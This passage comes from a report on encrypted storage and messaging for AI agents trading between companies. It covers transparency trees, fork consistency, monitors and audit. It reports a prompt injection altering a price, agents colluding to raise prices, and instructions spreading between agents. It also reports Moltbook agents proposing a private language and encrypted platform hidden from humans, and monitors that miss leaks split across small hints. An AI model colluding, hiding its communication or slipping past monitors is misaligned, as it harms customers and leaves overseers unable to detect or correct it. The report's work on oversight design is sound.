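The hosting company can hide the latest link in a signed chain, such as the one that removed the sales agent, and the rest of the chain still looks valid. The manufacturer's software would then keep using a key that the retired agent can open.

To prevent this, a FOKS server publishes a single hash that covers every chain it holds. It builds a Merkle tree whose leaves contain hashes of the chains' links. The server hashes neighbouring leaves together, then hashes the results together, until only one value, the root, is left. A change to any leaf changes the root. To prove that a leaf belongs to the tree, the server sends the neighbouring hash at each level, and the client recomputes the root from them. This takes about 20 hashes in a balanced tree with a million leaves.

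The server signs and numbers each root. Krohn calls the structure a transparency tree and each numbered version of it an epoch. A new epoch should appear within 15 seconds of any change to a chain. When the manufacturer's software looks up the foundry team, it receives the signed root, a proof for each link, and a proof that the tree contains no further link. To hide the removal of the sales agent, the server has to sign the root of a tree that omits the removal.

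The software also checks that each new root continues from the last one it saved. Suppose it last connected at epoch 1000 and the server is now at epoch 1243. Checking all 243 epochs in between would be slow, so each root is published with the hashes of several earlier roots, known as skip pointers. In an example from Krohn's lecture, eight steps are enough:

1243 → 1242 → 1240 → 1232 → 1216 → 1152 → 1024 → 1008 → 1000

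The steps vary in length because an epoch can point back only as far as the largest power of two that divides its number. Epoch 1243 is odd, so it can point back only one epoch, while epoch 1152 is divisible by 128 and can point back 128. Every arrow is a hash, so the server can't alter epoch 1000 without breaking the path.

The tree also exposes backdated signatures. Say the sales manager loses her laptop and revokes it. A thief extracts its key and, with the hosting company's help, signs a link that adds a stranger to the foundry team, dated the day before the revocation. The revocation contains the tree's root at the time she made it. The thief's link is not in the tree under that root, so other members' software rejects it.

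The hosting company could also falsely tell the supplier that the manufacturer has removed the foundry team. FOKS therefore gives every new member a secret removal key and records a commitment to it in the chain. A real removal includes a statement authenticated with that key. If the server can't produce this statement, the supplier's software warns of possible tampering.

### Forks, and how the two companies can catch one

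Skip pointers show that one history is consistent, but the host could keep two histories and show a different one to each company. *Building secure file systems out of Byzantine storage* (Mazières and Shasha, 2002) defines fork consistency for this situation. Under fork consistency, if the server hides even one of a user's changes from another user, the two can never see each other's changes again without detecting the deception.

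Li and colleagues explain how this works with a deliberately simple file system, in which every signature covers the new operation and the entire history before it. With the order file, an attack would go like this:

1. The supplier's agent enters a delivery date of 3 March, and both companies see it.
2. The supplier's agent moves the date to 17 March. The hosting company hides this change from the manufacturer.
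3. The purchasing agent raises the quantity to 12,000. It signs a history that contains the first date and the new quantity, but not the second date.
4. If the hosting company now passes the new quantity to the supplier, the supplier's software sees that its own last change is missing from the signed history and raises an alarm.

The hosting company can avoid the alarm only by permanently hiding each company's edits from the other. Each would then see a file that the other had apparently stopped editing. Meanwhile, the manufacturer would be planning its assembly line around the wrong date.

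Fork consistency therefore makes the attack hard to sustain but doesn't prevent it. According to Li and colleagues, no stronger protection is possible unless a trusted party is online. If the supplier's agent changes the date and then disconnects, the purchasing agent cannot tell whether it has missed a change.

The companies can find a fork by comparing roots outside the node. Their agents could include the latest root in the encrypted messages they send each other, if a different company runs the relay. Li and colleagues suggest a trusted machine that only updates one file every five seconds. Any two users who can see its updates know that any fork between them is at most five seconds old. Keybase recorded its roots on public blockchains, where everyone could see the same value.

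In FOKS, both companies' software saves the signed roots it receives. If the hosting company signs two different roots for the same epoch, Krohn considers the pair definitive proof of misconduct. An outside auditor can check it without decryption keys.

### Encrypted Spaces

FOKS lets a team share keys and files. Encrypted Spaces offers a shared database where the agents could update one row of the order without uploading the whole file. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab released its white paper and prototype in June 2026 with Microsoft Research and independent researchers (Berkman Klein Center, *Applied Social Media Lab Launches Encrypted Spaces*, 2026).

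Encrypted Spaces' *Encrypted Collaboration Spaces*, the guide to the prototype, describes a space as shared application data with four supporting parts, making five components in all:

- the data itself, such as the rows of the order;
- a list of members that can change;
- encryption keys that the members share;
- an authenticated history of every operation, called the changelog;
- a database of the current contents, which members can check against that history.

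The application's developer writes a schema that specifies which data to encrypt and which to leave readable so that the server can search it. For the housings, the developer might encrypt prices and quantities but leave the order's status readable. The purchasing agent could then ask the server for all late orders, but the hosting company would also learn how many orders were late, which the supplier might not like.

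Each entry in the changelog contains the hash of the previous entry, and the server can only add entries at the end. When the supplier's agent changes a price, the server adds the encrypted change to the changelog and updates the database, which it stores as a Merkle tree. When the purchasing agent asks for that price, the server sends the encrypted row with a proof. The purchasing agent's software checks that the proof leads to the database root in the latest changelog entry. If it doesn't, the software rejects the answer.

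The software must also verify that the server reached this root by applying the changes correctly. Encrypted Spaces has the server produce a zero-knowledge proof of this, which shows that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing the data involved. The agent can then catch up by checking one short proof instead of replaying every change since its last visit, which would be slow after a long absence.

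The rules can specify who may write to which rows. If only the supplier may change delivery dates, the server can't apply a change by the manufacturer unnoticed. The proof can't show that the foundry can meet the 17 March date. It also doesn't rule out a fork, because the server could produce valid proofs for two different histories.

Removing a member changes the shared keys without re-encrypting the stored data. Members can choose whether a newcomer sees older data, and they can delete everything before a certain point so that neither the server nor future members can read it. The companies would have to check any deletion against their legal duties to keep records.

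Members can verify who wrote each entry, but the system is designed not to produce evidence that would convince an outsider. This suits private groups better than trading partners. It protects an activist whose colleague turns informer, but if the supplier later denied having offered €41, the manufacturer couldn't prove the offer to a court from the database alone. The agents would have to store separately signed offers in the database, like the Governed Objects that Chapman proposes for messages.

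Encrypted Spaces is a research preview, and its developers warn against using it for sensitive data. The prototype's server accepts whatever identity a client claims. By default, the software also accepts fake zero-knowledge proofs, which are quicker to produce during testing.

Microsoft Research's *Encrypted Spaces* uses a central server for each space, so it is not a federation. Two companies could still share a space if they agreed on who would run the server. The paper describes plans to explore a similar arrangement with Project Resolve, which studies how community organisations, health workers and other institutions coordinate care.

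### Keyhive and edits made offline

Keyhive, from the research lab Ink & Switch, cannot rely on a central server to put everyone's changes in one order, because its users may work offline for long periods and exchange changes directly. Servers can relay the encrypted data, but the system doesn't depend on them.

Keyhive works with Automerge, software that keeps a full copy of a document on every device. Automerge uses a conflict-free replicated data type, a way of recording edits so that all copies end up identical even if the edits arrive in different orders. Each client decrypts the edits and merges them itself.

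Identical copies can still contain a bad order. Suppose that while the agents are disconnected, the purchasing agent raises the quantity from 10,000 to 12,000 and the sales agent brings the delivery forward by two weeks. The merged file lists 12,000 housings for the earlier date, which the foundry never agreed to. Ink & Switch's *Keyhive* relies on people to correct such mistakes by hand. Agents would need a rule, for example that an order binds the companies only after both have signed the merged version.

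Changes to the group's keys can conflict too. MLS, the group messaging standard, relies on a server to choose between simultaneous key changes. Suppose a thief has copied the sales agent's keys, and the sales agent and purchasing agent both replace their keys while disconnected. The purchasing agent encrypts its new secret using the sales agent's old key, because it hasn't seen the new one. If the software kept only the purchasing agent's change, the thief could keep reading. Keyhive's method, BeeKEM, keeps both changes until someone makes another key change that takes account of both. If a member replaces its keys while others are removing it, the removal takes precedence.

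Working offline also weakens forward secrecy. An agent that comes back after a week needs its older secrets to decrypt what the others encrypted for it in the meantime. BeeKEM lets the application set how many to keep. Keeping three allows longer separations than keeping one, but a thief gets three secrets instead of one. Keyhive as a whole gives up forward secrecy anyway, because each encrypted chunk of a document contains the keys to the chunks that came before it. A retired agent that got the ciphertext could therefore decrypt everything up to its removal.

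Some disputes are hard to settle without a server. A retired agent can backdate an edit to before its removal, and no signed root exists to show that the edit is late. Two administrators might also remove each other at the same time, which could easily happen if the manufacturer and supplier fell out. Ink & Switch lists both among the difficult cases.

### What encrypted storage costs

The loss of search is the drawback companies would notice first. In FOKS, the server can find a file by its exact name, because the client sends an HMAC of the name, but it can't search for every order above €40. The purchasing agent would have to download and decrypt the orders or keep its own index. Encrypted Spaces can search any field that the schema leaves readable, and Microsoft Research lists private searching of hidden fields as future work.

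Clients also do the merging and tidying that a server normally does. Automerge's ordinary server reads a document and compresses its history of edits before sending it to a new device. A server with only ciphertext can't do this, so Keyhive's clients compress older edits into larger and larger chunks before encrypting them. CryptPad's clients regularly upload a complete copy of the document, marked so that the server can recognise it. A new user then downloads only a recent copy and the changes made since.

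Merging on the clients is fast enough for a small group. Cottone, Kaviani and colleagues (2026), in *Acumen*, tested an encrypted editor with 25 users each typing 60 words a minute and found a negligible slowdown. Acumen also lets a newcomer check the current document without seeing earlier drafts. Existing members sign short summaries of their own copies, and the newcomer's software compares the copy it received with those summaries. A carrier that joined the housings order late could confirm that its copy was genuine, and it would not see the prices the companies had rejected and deleted unless an existing member showed it the old drafts.

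Krohn recommends that each user have at least two devices, one of which can be a backup key written on paper, because nobody can reset a lost key and a user who loses every device can no longer read their data. If the supplier ran its only agent on one rented machine and somebody deleted that machine, the supplier would lose its private files. The order file would survive, because the manufacturer's agents have their own access to it and could invite a new foundry team. Extra devices make such a loss less likely, but each one is another place a key could be stolen from.

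Encryption can't keep a node running or make a relay deliver messages, and neither FOKS nor Acumen guarantees availability. Keeping copies elsewhere addresses this, and Keyhive does so automatically by storing the whole document on each device. Li and colleagues note that a server that has lost its data can also rebuild it from the copies on users' machines without having to trust those machines, because every client checks what it receives.

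| | FOKS | Encrypted Spaces | Keyhive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | Many, under separate owners | One central server per space | Optional |
| What a new member can read | Older data as well as new | Whatever older data the members allow | The whole document history |
| Built for | People with several devices, and their teams | Apps for small groups that share sensitive data | Documents that people edit offline |
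| State of the software | In use, with a public server | Research prototype | Early preview without a security audit |

### Adapting these systems to agents

None of the systems in the table was built for AI agents, but FOKS has come closest by adding features for them. Its blog describes a connection that lets coding agents read and write a user's encrypted secrets through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI models to use outside tools. FOKS also has tokens for automated programs, so a company can set up a new machine without a person typing a code phrase from another device.

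These features give an agent access to its own user's secrets. Sharing an order file between two companies' agents would take more work, and the first problem is how often agents come and go. FOKS changes a team's keys whenever a member leaves. If the supplier started a new agent for every order and retired 200 a day, the foundry team would need 200 key changes a day, and so would every team that the foundry team had joined. The supplier could avoid this by giving the keys to one long-lived program that reads and writes the file for all its agents, but that program would then have to control what each agent may see.

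Krohn also assumes that the software at each end behaves properly, and says FOKS offers no guarantees if it doesn't. An agent can break this assumption without anyone stealing a key. If a prompt injection makes the sales agent change the price to €31, its software encrypts and signs the change as usual, and the purchasing agent's software accepts it as genuine.

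## The case for letting outside overseers see what agents do

The manufacturer would probably question a price of €31, because that is far below the €41 it agreed to. A price that is slightly too high is harder to notice, especially if every foundry quotes it.

Suppose three foundries sell housings to 40 manufacturers through the same node, and each tells its sales agent to earn as much as it can. From the orders they win and lose, the agents learn that their competitors match every price cut, so cutting gains nothing, and often follow a price increase. Over several months the price rises from €41 to €46, though no foundry asked for this and no agent proposed it to another. Each foundry's records show its agent responding sensibly to the market, and each manufacturer's records show three similar quotes. If the hosting company could read the messages, it could see the three foundries raising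 their prices together for all 40 customers.

### Failures that span several companies

Reid and colleagues call this algorithmic collusion. They cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms that had no explicit way to communicate. Those algorithms did not use language models, and the evidence for agents that do comes only from simulations so far. Collusion is a particularly good argument for outside oversight because the companies whose agents collude profit from it, so they have little reason to look for it and even less to report it.

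Other failures hurt the companies involved, but each company sees only its own part. If one foundry cuts its price by 1%, all 40 purchasing agents might order from it on the same afternoon. If it then raises its price, they might all move to the next foundry. Each manufacturer's log shows one reasonable purchase, while the foundries face violent swings in demand. Reid and colleagues compare this to the flash crash of 2010, when algorithmic trading helped to briefly wipe about $1 trillion off US share values.

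Agents can also pass a malicious instruction from one to another. One company might notice an oddly worded message, and another might notice an unexpected request to its software. Neither would have much reason to connect the two, but an operator that could read both companies' traffic might find the same text in each.

A shared node is a good place to look for such patterns because both sides of every conversation pass through it, but it isn't always enough. If the three foundries use three different nodes, each operator sees only a third of the market. The foundries' agents also never need to message each other, so the evidence against them is in their quotes to customers.

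### A monitor and a way to step in

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a set of shared systems for agents, including an "oversight layer". This layer consists of a monitor that detects when an agent needs outside intervention and an interface through which someone can intervene, for example by rejecting the agent's action or giving it information it lacks.

A manufacturer could require approval for any order above €400,000. When its purchasing agent is about to accept 10,000 housings at €41 each, the monitor pauses the €410,000 order. The procurement manager can then approve it, reject it, or tell the agent that the warehouse already has 2,000 housings. Banks do something similar when they freeze a card after an unusual payment. The monitor also records who approved what, which helps settle responsibility later, and an insurer could use the record of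 rejected actions to judge how reliable an agent is.

Chan and colleagues suggest that someone other than the user could oversee an agent, such as a manager who reviews the agents of individual employees. A trusted automated system could handle the alerts if there are too many for people. They warn that people ignore frequent or complicated alerts and tend to trust automated systems without checking them. A more capable AI monitor may miss less but costs more to run. Chan and colleagues also doubt that the market will supply enough oversight, because an AI company may hesitate to let users restrict activities that earn it money.

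Their examples imply that a monitor needs several kinds of information, and encryption removes only some of them:

| Information | Monitor inside the manufacturer | Monitor at a node that can read traffic | Monitor at a node that holds only ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| The purchasing agent's instructions and spending limit | Yes | No | No |
| Its use of internal tools, and any reasoning it writes down | Yes | No | No |
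| Its messages to the supplier, and the order file | Yes | Yes | No |
| Messages between other companies | No | Yes, if they use this node | No |
| Who exchanges messages, and when | For its own agents | For everyone who uses the node | For everyone who uses the node |

Encryption therefore prevents a monitor at the node from reading the messages and the order files. Even with readable traffic, that monitor could not have detected that €410,000 was over the limit, because it never had the agent's instructions. Encryption doesn't affect the manufacturer's own monitor, which works on the machine where the agent decrypts its messages. But that monitor can't compare the manufacturer's quotes with those that the other 39 customers receive.

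The manufacturer's monitor also has a weakness unrelated to encryption. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI models' written reasoning is becoming less informative about what they are doing. If a company can rely less on an agent's stated reasons, it has to rely more on the agent's messages and actions.

The operator of an encrypted node can suspend an agent or hold back its traffic, but it can't stop one bad offer and let the rest through. Chan and colleagues also propose separate channels for agents' traffic to online services. If a malicious instruction were spreading, a service could close the agents' channel and keep serving human customers, knowing only which traffic came from agents.

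### Controls that work without reading messages

When several organisations share an environment under common rules, a company can see everything its own agents do and still miss a wider pattern in which they take part. Reid and colleagues call this failure the population-scale monitoring gap.

Two other oversight failures carry over from agents inside a single company. One is saturation, in which agents make decisions faster than people can review them. Reviewers start approving requests by reflex and eventually lose the skills needed to find a mistake. The other is illegibility, in which the reasons for a decision are scattered across several agents' logs, and a reviewer struggles to put them together even if every log is complete.

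The controls that Reid and colleagues propose fall to different parties:

| Control | Who can apply it | Does the overseer need to read messages? |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on each reviewer's workload, and planted errors to test whether reviewers catch them | Each company, for its own agents | Yes, but the company can already read them |
| A readable form attached to each handoff between agents | Each company; the shared infrastructure can enforce a common format | No |
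| A graph of which agents pass information to which | Each company internally; a platform operator for traffic between companies | No |
| Compulsory reports of incidents to the other participants | The agreement between the companies | No |
| Monitoring of the whole population of agents | Whoever runs the shared infrastructure, using data the agreement obliges companies to share | For some patterns |
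| Automatic pauses or speed limits when a pattern looks dangerous | Whoever runs the shared infrastructure | Only if the trigger depends on content |

The readable form states the objective, the sending and receiving agents, the delegated task and the relevant context. A reviewer can follow the outline of a negotiation from these forms without opening the messages. Reid and colleagues introduce the idea for agents inside one company, where a frank description does no harm. Between companies, a form reading "quote for 10,000 steel housings, delivery by March" would reveal the order to the hosting company, just as an unencrypted AgentMesh knock would. The agents could instead write only "request for quotation" or encrypt the full form for a named overseer. Either way, an overseer who can't open the message has to trust that the form describes it accurately.

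A graph of which agents exchange messages requires less trust, because the operator can draw it from traffic it already handles. Each agent is a point, and each exchange adds a line between two points. The graph shows when 40 purchasing agents contact one foundry on the same afternoon. It might also show a malicious instruction spreading, if an agent that normally deals with three companies suddenly contacts 30 and those 30 then do the same. An urgent product recall could look much the same, so the operator would have reason to ask questions but not to accuse anyone.

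The graph is little help with the three foundries, because their agents exchange the same number of messages with the same customers at €46 as they did at €41. Reid and colleagues suggest looking for synchronised price moves and for bids that reinforce each other, which requires knowing the prices. An overseer could still get these despite the encryption, because the companies' agreement could oblige every participant to report the price of each completed order. The foundries might prefer not to report, but the manufacturers are paying the extra €5 and would probably be glad to, and the overseer could work from their figures alone.

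All of this assumes that somebody runs the shared infrastructure. Reid and colleagues point out that when agents meet on the open internet, no platform operator sits between them, so nobody can draw the graph.

### What model providers find in their customers' prompts

Some model providers already search prompts, the text that customers and their agents send to a model, for signs of misuse. This is close to what advocates of visibility want.

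Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a group used the company's Claude models for espionage. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and links it to the Russian state. The group used AI to research targets, build phishing sites, break into networks and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, to reach particular guests. Anthropic's investigators identified more than 20 organisations that the group had attacked, scouted or planned to attack, and then disrupted the operation.

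A drone company that discovered the theft would have known only about its own mailboxes, and a Wi-Fi company only about its own network. Anthropic could connect them because the same customer was using Claude against both. This is good evidence that one well-placed observer can find what the victims can't. It is weaker evidence about federations, because the harm came from a single group of attackers rather than from a failure between two honest companies' agents. The account also comes from Anthropic itself, and a company's published successes don't show how much it missed. The same limitation applies to its figure of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

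If providers could not see prompts, they would still get some leads. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists outside intelligence partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools. But investigators could no longer search an account's history to find out who else its owner had attacked. Short retention also limits such investigations, though less severely. Anthropic said it kept customers' prompts and outputs for 30 days because espionage and extortion campaigns can be detected only when its software examines many requests together.

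Business customers objected to Anthropic's data retention rule. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that companies found it difficult to use the models with sensitive information. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a replacement that should eventually let customers avoid retention while the company continues to look for misuse. OpenAI had previewed a similar system the month before. The customer keeps the content on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it under encryption keys that the customer controls. Automated software then looks for patterns across related requests and returns limited safety signals without revealing the prompts, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*.

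Encrypting messages between agents doesn't hide them from the model provider. If the purchasing agent and the sales agent both run on Claude, Anthropic receives both sides of the negotiation, even though the hosting company can read neither. But a provider sees only its own customers' traffic, and nothing from a company that runs an open model on its own machines.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. People could read it, but only agents were supposed to post. Within days, one agent complained that "the humans are screenshotting us", and others then proposed a private language for agents only, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. Gizmodo's *AI Agents Have Their Own Social Network Now* reports that agents in other posts suggested an end-to-end encrypted platform that humans could not see. One agent claimed to have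 built it, but the website it pointed to appeared to be empty.

These posts alarmed many readers, but fake posts caused some of the alarm. Platformer found that many of the most popular posts about Moltbook on X were not genuine, and that several about agents wanting privacy seemed to advertise commercial services. Even a genuine post may be weak evidence of what an agent would do. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, that the models were trained on Reddit and on science fiction about AI, so an agent told to post on such a site will produce a mixture of the two. *When Agents Talk* (2026) adds that people wrote the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules.

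Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate agents that ran by themselves from those that people were prompting. The software behind most agents wakes them on a regular schedule, typically every four hours or more. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. One that waits one hour three times and then 13 hours has the same average gap but scores above 1, which suggests that a person was stepping in.

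Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classed as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which he classed as human-influenced. Li also traced six viral phenomena, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Irregular timing can have other causes, such as an unreliable server, so a high score suggests human influence but doesn't prove it. Evidence from a 44-hour shutdown supports the score, though. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

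Agents wrote at least some of the posts. Platformer notes that the writer Scott Alexander connected his own agent to the site, which produced posts much like the others. Li agrees that tens of thousands of agents were reading and answering each other.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the security company's researchers found a key to Moltbook's database in code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. The key worked because the operator had not switched on the database's access rules. The researchers could read 4,060 private conversations between agents, all stored without encryption. Some contained passwords to other services, including keys for OpenAI accounts. The researchers could also change any post on the site, and so feed instructions to thousands of agents. Moltbook closed access to the private messages about two hours after Wiz reported the flaw.

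Supporters of visibility can point out that outsiders found the fakes and the spam because the posts were public. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant malicious instructions, 60 of them duplicate posts from one source. *Mind Viruses* (2026) examines a post containing an instruction for agents to copy its text into everything they wrote afterwards. When the researchers plotted the posts with this text by account and time, they found that seven bots posting at the same steady rate had produced most of what looked like spread from agent to agent. A few other agents followed the instruction, but none of their readers passed it on.

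Supporters of encryption can point to the 4,060 conversations and to Li's method, which uses only the times of posts. An encrypted service would still have those times. *Mind Viruses* also relied on the content of posts, because the researchers had to read them to know which ones to plot.

### Who else can read a readable node

The main objection to a readable node is that thieves, rivals and governments may get at the same messages as well-meaning overseers. Anthropic's own report describes how criminals linked to an extortion group called ShinyHunters broke into one software company and used its systems to take data from about 200 of its customers. A node that can read the traffic of 43 companies would be a similarly attractive target. Adding a monitor doesn't necessarily make the node safer, because the monitor needs access to everything it checks. In another case in the report, attackers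 tricked an AI vendor's automated evaluation system into giving them the credentials it held, including keys to several providers' models.

A court can also stop an operator from deleting data it can read. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) reports that a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep even the ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted or made temporary. Readable copies create the same problem even when the messages come from an encrypted service. A Fortune (2026) article on a ChatGPT plug-in for Apple's Messages app quotes a warning that copies stored on another company's servers could become a "side door" for hackers, insiders, governments or law enforcement.

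Automated monitoring reduces the number of people who read the content, but some people may still read it. In November 2025 OpenAI announced a long-term plan for client-side encryption of ChatGPT messages, which would keep anyone else, "even OpenAI", from reading them. According to the same announcement, quoted in Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025), automated systems may pass the most serious cases to a small, vetted team. If that team can read a flagged conversation, then somebody besides the user can decrypt it, and a court could order them to do so.

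Chan and colleagues leave open who should have access to the information that an oversight layer produces. The question gets harder when more than one company is involved. If a German manufacturer buys from a Turkish foundry through a node in Ireland, at least three governments might claim the right to see that information, and perhaps neither company trusts all three.

Defenders of encryption would rather have overseers ask the companies that hold the keys. A competition authority investigating the three foundries could collect the quotes from the 40 manufacturers that received them, since each manufacturer can decrypt its own. That would be slower than reading the quotes at the node, and somebody would first have to suspect that €46 was too much.

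## The case for audit by the organisations that hold the keys

Encryption can prevent the hosting company from reading the negotiation while still letting the manufacturer read it on its own agent's machine. Under this middle view, each company monitors its own agent at the endpoint, before encryption and after decryption, and opens its records to an auditor when there is a reason to.

This kind of audit depends on the right company having the keys. A supplier that hires its sales agent from a broker needs a contract that entitles it to the broker's logs or to a copy of the keys.

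### What AgentMesh checks at each end

AgentMesh belongs to Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that companies can adopt in stages. Microsoft (2026) suggests starting with the policy engine, which compares each proposed action with the company's rules and allows or blocks it. In AgentMesh the policy engine runs before the agent encrypts a message and again after the agent decrypts one. The software also logs every attempt to send or receive. Microsoft's specification gives these three steps different information:

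| Information | Check before sending | Check after receiving | Audit entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sender and recipient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intent stated in the opening knock | Yes | No | No |
| Message number and age of the session | Yes | No | No |
| SHA-256 hash of the message | No | Yes | No |
| Message and session identifiers, time, and the policy decision | No | No | Yes |
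| The message itself | No | No | No |

Before the purchasing agent sends a message, the policy engine can stop it from writing to a supplier the company hasn't approved, or from continuing a conversation for more than an hour. The engine can't stop the agent from revealing its €45 ceiling, because the engine doesn't receive the text. When a message arrives, the engine can compare its hash with those of known malicious messages, but an attacker can produce a completely different hash by changing one character.

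An agent that accepts a knock can limit the conversation to, say, 100 messages. But the message number comes from the encryption software, which restarts its count whenever the other agent sends a new Diffie–Hellman value. If the two agents take turns, the count never gets past the first message, so a developer who wants to enforce the limit has to keep a separate count.

These gaps are fairly easy to close, since the readable text is on the same machine. Other parts of the toolkit already handle content. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* lists violations such as blocked text in an agent's output, and actions that need a person's approval. A manufacturer could use these rules to hold back any message that mentions €45, or to pause the step that commits it to a €410,000 order. A harder problem, which Microsoft acknowledges, is that AgentMesh evaluates messages one at a time,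 so an agent that revealed its ceiling in ten small hints could pass every check.

The manufacturer can also watch what the agent does on its machine. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes records of prompts, messages and tool calls from lower-level records of opened files and network connections. If the purchasing agent opens a file of stock levels, the manufacturer can't tell from the low-level records whether a manager asked for it, a malicious message prompted it, or the model made a mistake. AgentSight, a monitoring tool that the paper recommends as an example to follow, works inside the machine's operating system. It intercepts encrypted traffic, recovers what the agent and its language model sent each other, and matches this to the actions that followed.

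### Guessing a message from its hash

An audit entry without content reveals little, but it can't show what the supplier offered. Adding a hash of the message seems to solve this, because the company can produce the message later and the auditor can hash it and compare the two hashes. Microsoft's audit specification has an optional field for a hash of an action's arguments, the details the agent supplied, such as a quantity and a price.

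The trouble is that business messages are predictable. Suppose the log contains the hash of an order for 10,000 housings, and a rival who gets hold of the log wants to know the price. If the price lies between €35.00 and €50.00, there are only 1,501 possibilities. The rival hashes the order at each price and looks for the hash that matches, which takes a laptop well under a second. Microsoft's software makes this easier by writing the arguments in a fixed format before hashing them, so the rival doesn't have to guess the spacing or the order of the fields. (An order inside one of Chapman's Governed Objects would be much harder to guess, because it includes a signature that the rival can't compute.)

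Deleting the order may not keep it secret. Under the specification, a company deletes audit entries after 90 days by default but keeps the hashes that link them. A rival who knows the rest of an entry can use its hash to test guesses about the deleted part.

A company can prevent guessing by logging HMAC(*k*, *m*) instead, where *m* is the message and *k* is a secret key, because nobody can test a guess without *k*. But an auditor needs *k* to check even one entry, and could then test guesses against every other entry made with the same key.

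A commitment that uses new randomness for each entry avoids this:

1. The manufacturer's software picks a random 32-byte value *r* for this entry alone.
2. It logs *c* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *m*), the hash of *r* and *m* joined together.
3. It stores *r* with the message, outside the log.
4. To prove what the message was, the manufacturer shows the auditor *r* and *m*, and the auditor recomputes *c*.

*Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) defines the two properties that a commitment needs. It is hiding if nobody can feasibly tell *c* from a random string, and binding if nobody can feasibly find two different messages that fit the same *c*. The rival would now have to guess *r* as well as the price, and *r* has 2^256 possible values. The manufacturer can't later claim that the entry recorded €38 instead of €41. Opening one entry doesn't help the auditor with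 any other, and once the manufacturer has deleted *r* and *m*, the remaining *c* is useless to a rival.

### Keeping a readable log

A commitment is useful only if somebody keeps the message. The simplest arrangement is for each company to keep a readable log and show the auditor the relevant part. Both agents can decrypt the whole negotiation, so the auditor can ask each company for its copy and compare the two. Microsoft's audit format has an optional field for such details, and its sample entry includes an agent's search query in plain text. The specification recommends support for encrypting sensitive fields.

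The log undoes the forward secrecy of the agents' messages, because a thief who gets the log's key can read a year of them, including whatever the supplier wrote in confidence. The supplier can't tell how well the manufacturer protects its log or who has seen it.

Ordinary office software already gives companies this kind of control over encrypted records. Google offers businesses client-side encryption for Gmail, Drive and other Workspace services. The user's browser encrypts and decrypts the content, using keys from a service that Google doesn't run. Google's *Client-side encryption FAQ* contrasts this with end-to-end encryption, in which each device generates its own keys and the employer can't control them. With client-side encryption, an administrator decides who may use the keys and can cut off an employee's access even to a key the employee created.

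If the company needs to examine its staff's files, an administrator can search the archive by title or owner, export the files and run a decryption program. According to Google's *Decrypt exported client-side encrypted files and email*, the program has to query the key service, which rejects the request unless the administrator has the right credentials. A thief would need both the files from Google and the keys from the service.

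The company gives up some protection in return. Google can't scan the encrypted files and mail for phishing or malware, and its tools for preventing leaks can check a file's title and labels but not its content. Administrators can't search the archive by content either. Two companies that share an order file would also have to agree on whose key service to use, because the company that controls it could lock the other out.

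### Adding the auditor to the conversation

If the agents use MLS, they can add an auditor's software to the group. It can then decrypt each new message, so the auditor doesn't have to wait for a company to hand over its log. This isn't possible in AgentMesh yet, but Microsoft plans to add MLS groups in AgentMesh's second version.

Adding an auditor secretly is difficult. Chapman requires whoever adds a member to send every other member a notice called a commit, which their software needs to derive the new group keys. If the manufacturer added an auditor and kept the commit from the supplier, the sales agent couldn't decrypt the next message, and the supplier would have reason to investigate. Chapman also lets a group give one member the sole right to add and remove others. If the manufacturer had that right, the supplier could see that an auditor had been added but could do nothing about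 it except stop sending messages.

The supplier's staff will notice the auditor only if somebody checks who is in the group. An application's own list of participants can differ from the MLS membership, which Chapman treats as the authority on who can decrypt. The supplier's software should therefore read that membership directly and pause when an unfamiliar name appears.

New members can't decrypt earlier messages, so the auditor has to join at the start or ask one of the companies for what it missed. After joining, it receives every message, including those unrelated to the audit. An auditing firm that joined 500 negotiations would also be an attractive target. A thief who copied its keys could read new messages in all 500 groups until the firm changed the keys, and would probably find saved copies of old messages too.

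### Revealing one message, with proof

Message franking discloses much less. It lets a recipient reveal a single message and prove what the sender wrote, while the rest of the conversation stays private. Facebook uses it for abuse reports in its encrypted Secret Conversations. *Outside Looking In* (2022) argues that this is compatible with end-to-end encryption, because a participant chooses to reveal the message.

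For an offer of €41, it would work like this:

1. The sales agent makes a commitment to the offer. It encrypts the offer together with the random value that opens the commitment, and attaches the commitment where the node can see it.
2. The node can't read the offer. It uses a secret key of its own to compute a tag over the commitment and the sender's identity, and passes everything on.
3. The purchasing agent decrypts the offer and checks that it fits the commitment. If it doesn't, the agent rejects the message.
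4. In a dispute, the manufacturer gives the hosting company the offer, the random value, the commitment and the tag. The hosting company checks that the tag is its own and that the commitment opens to the offer.

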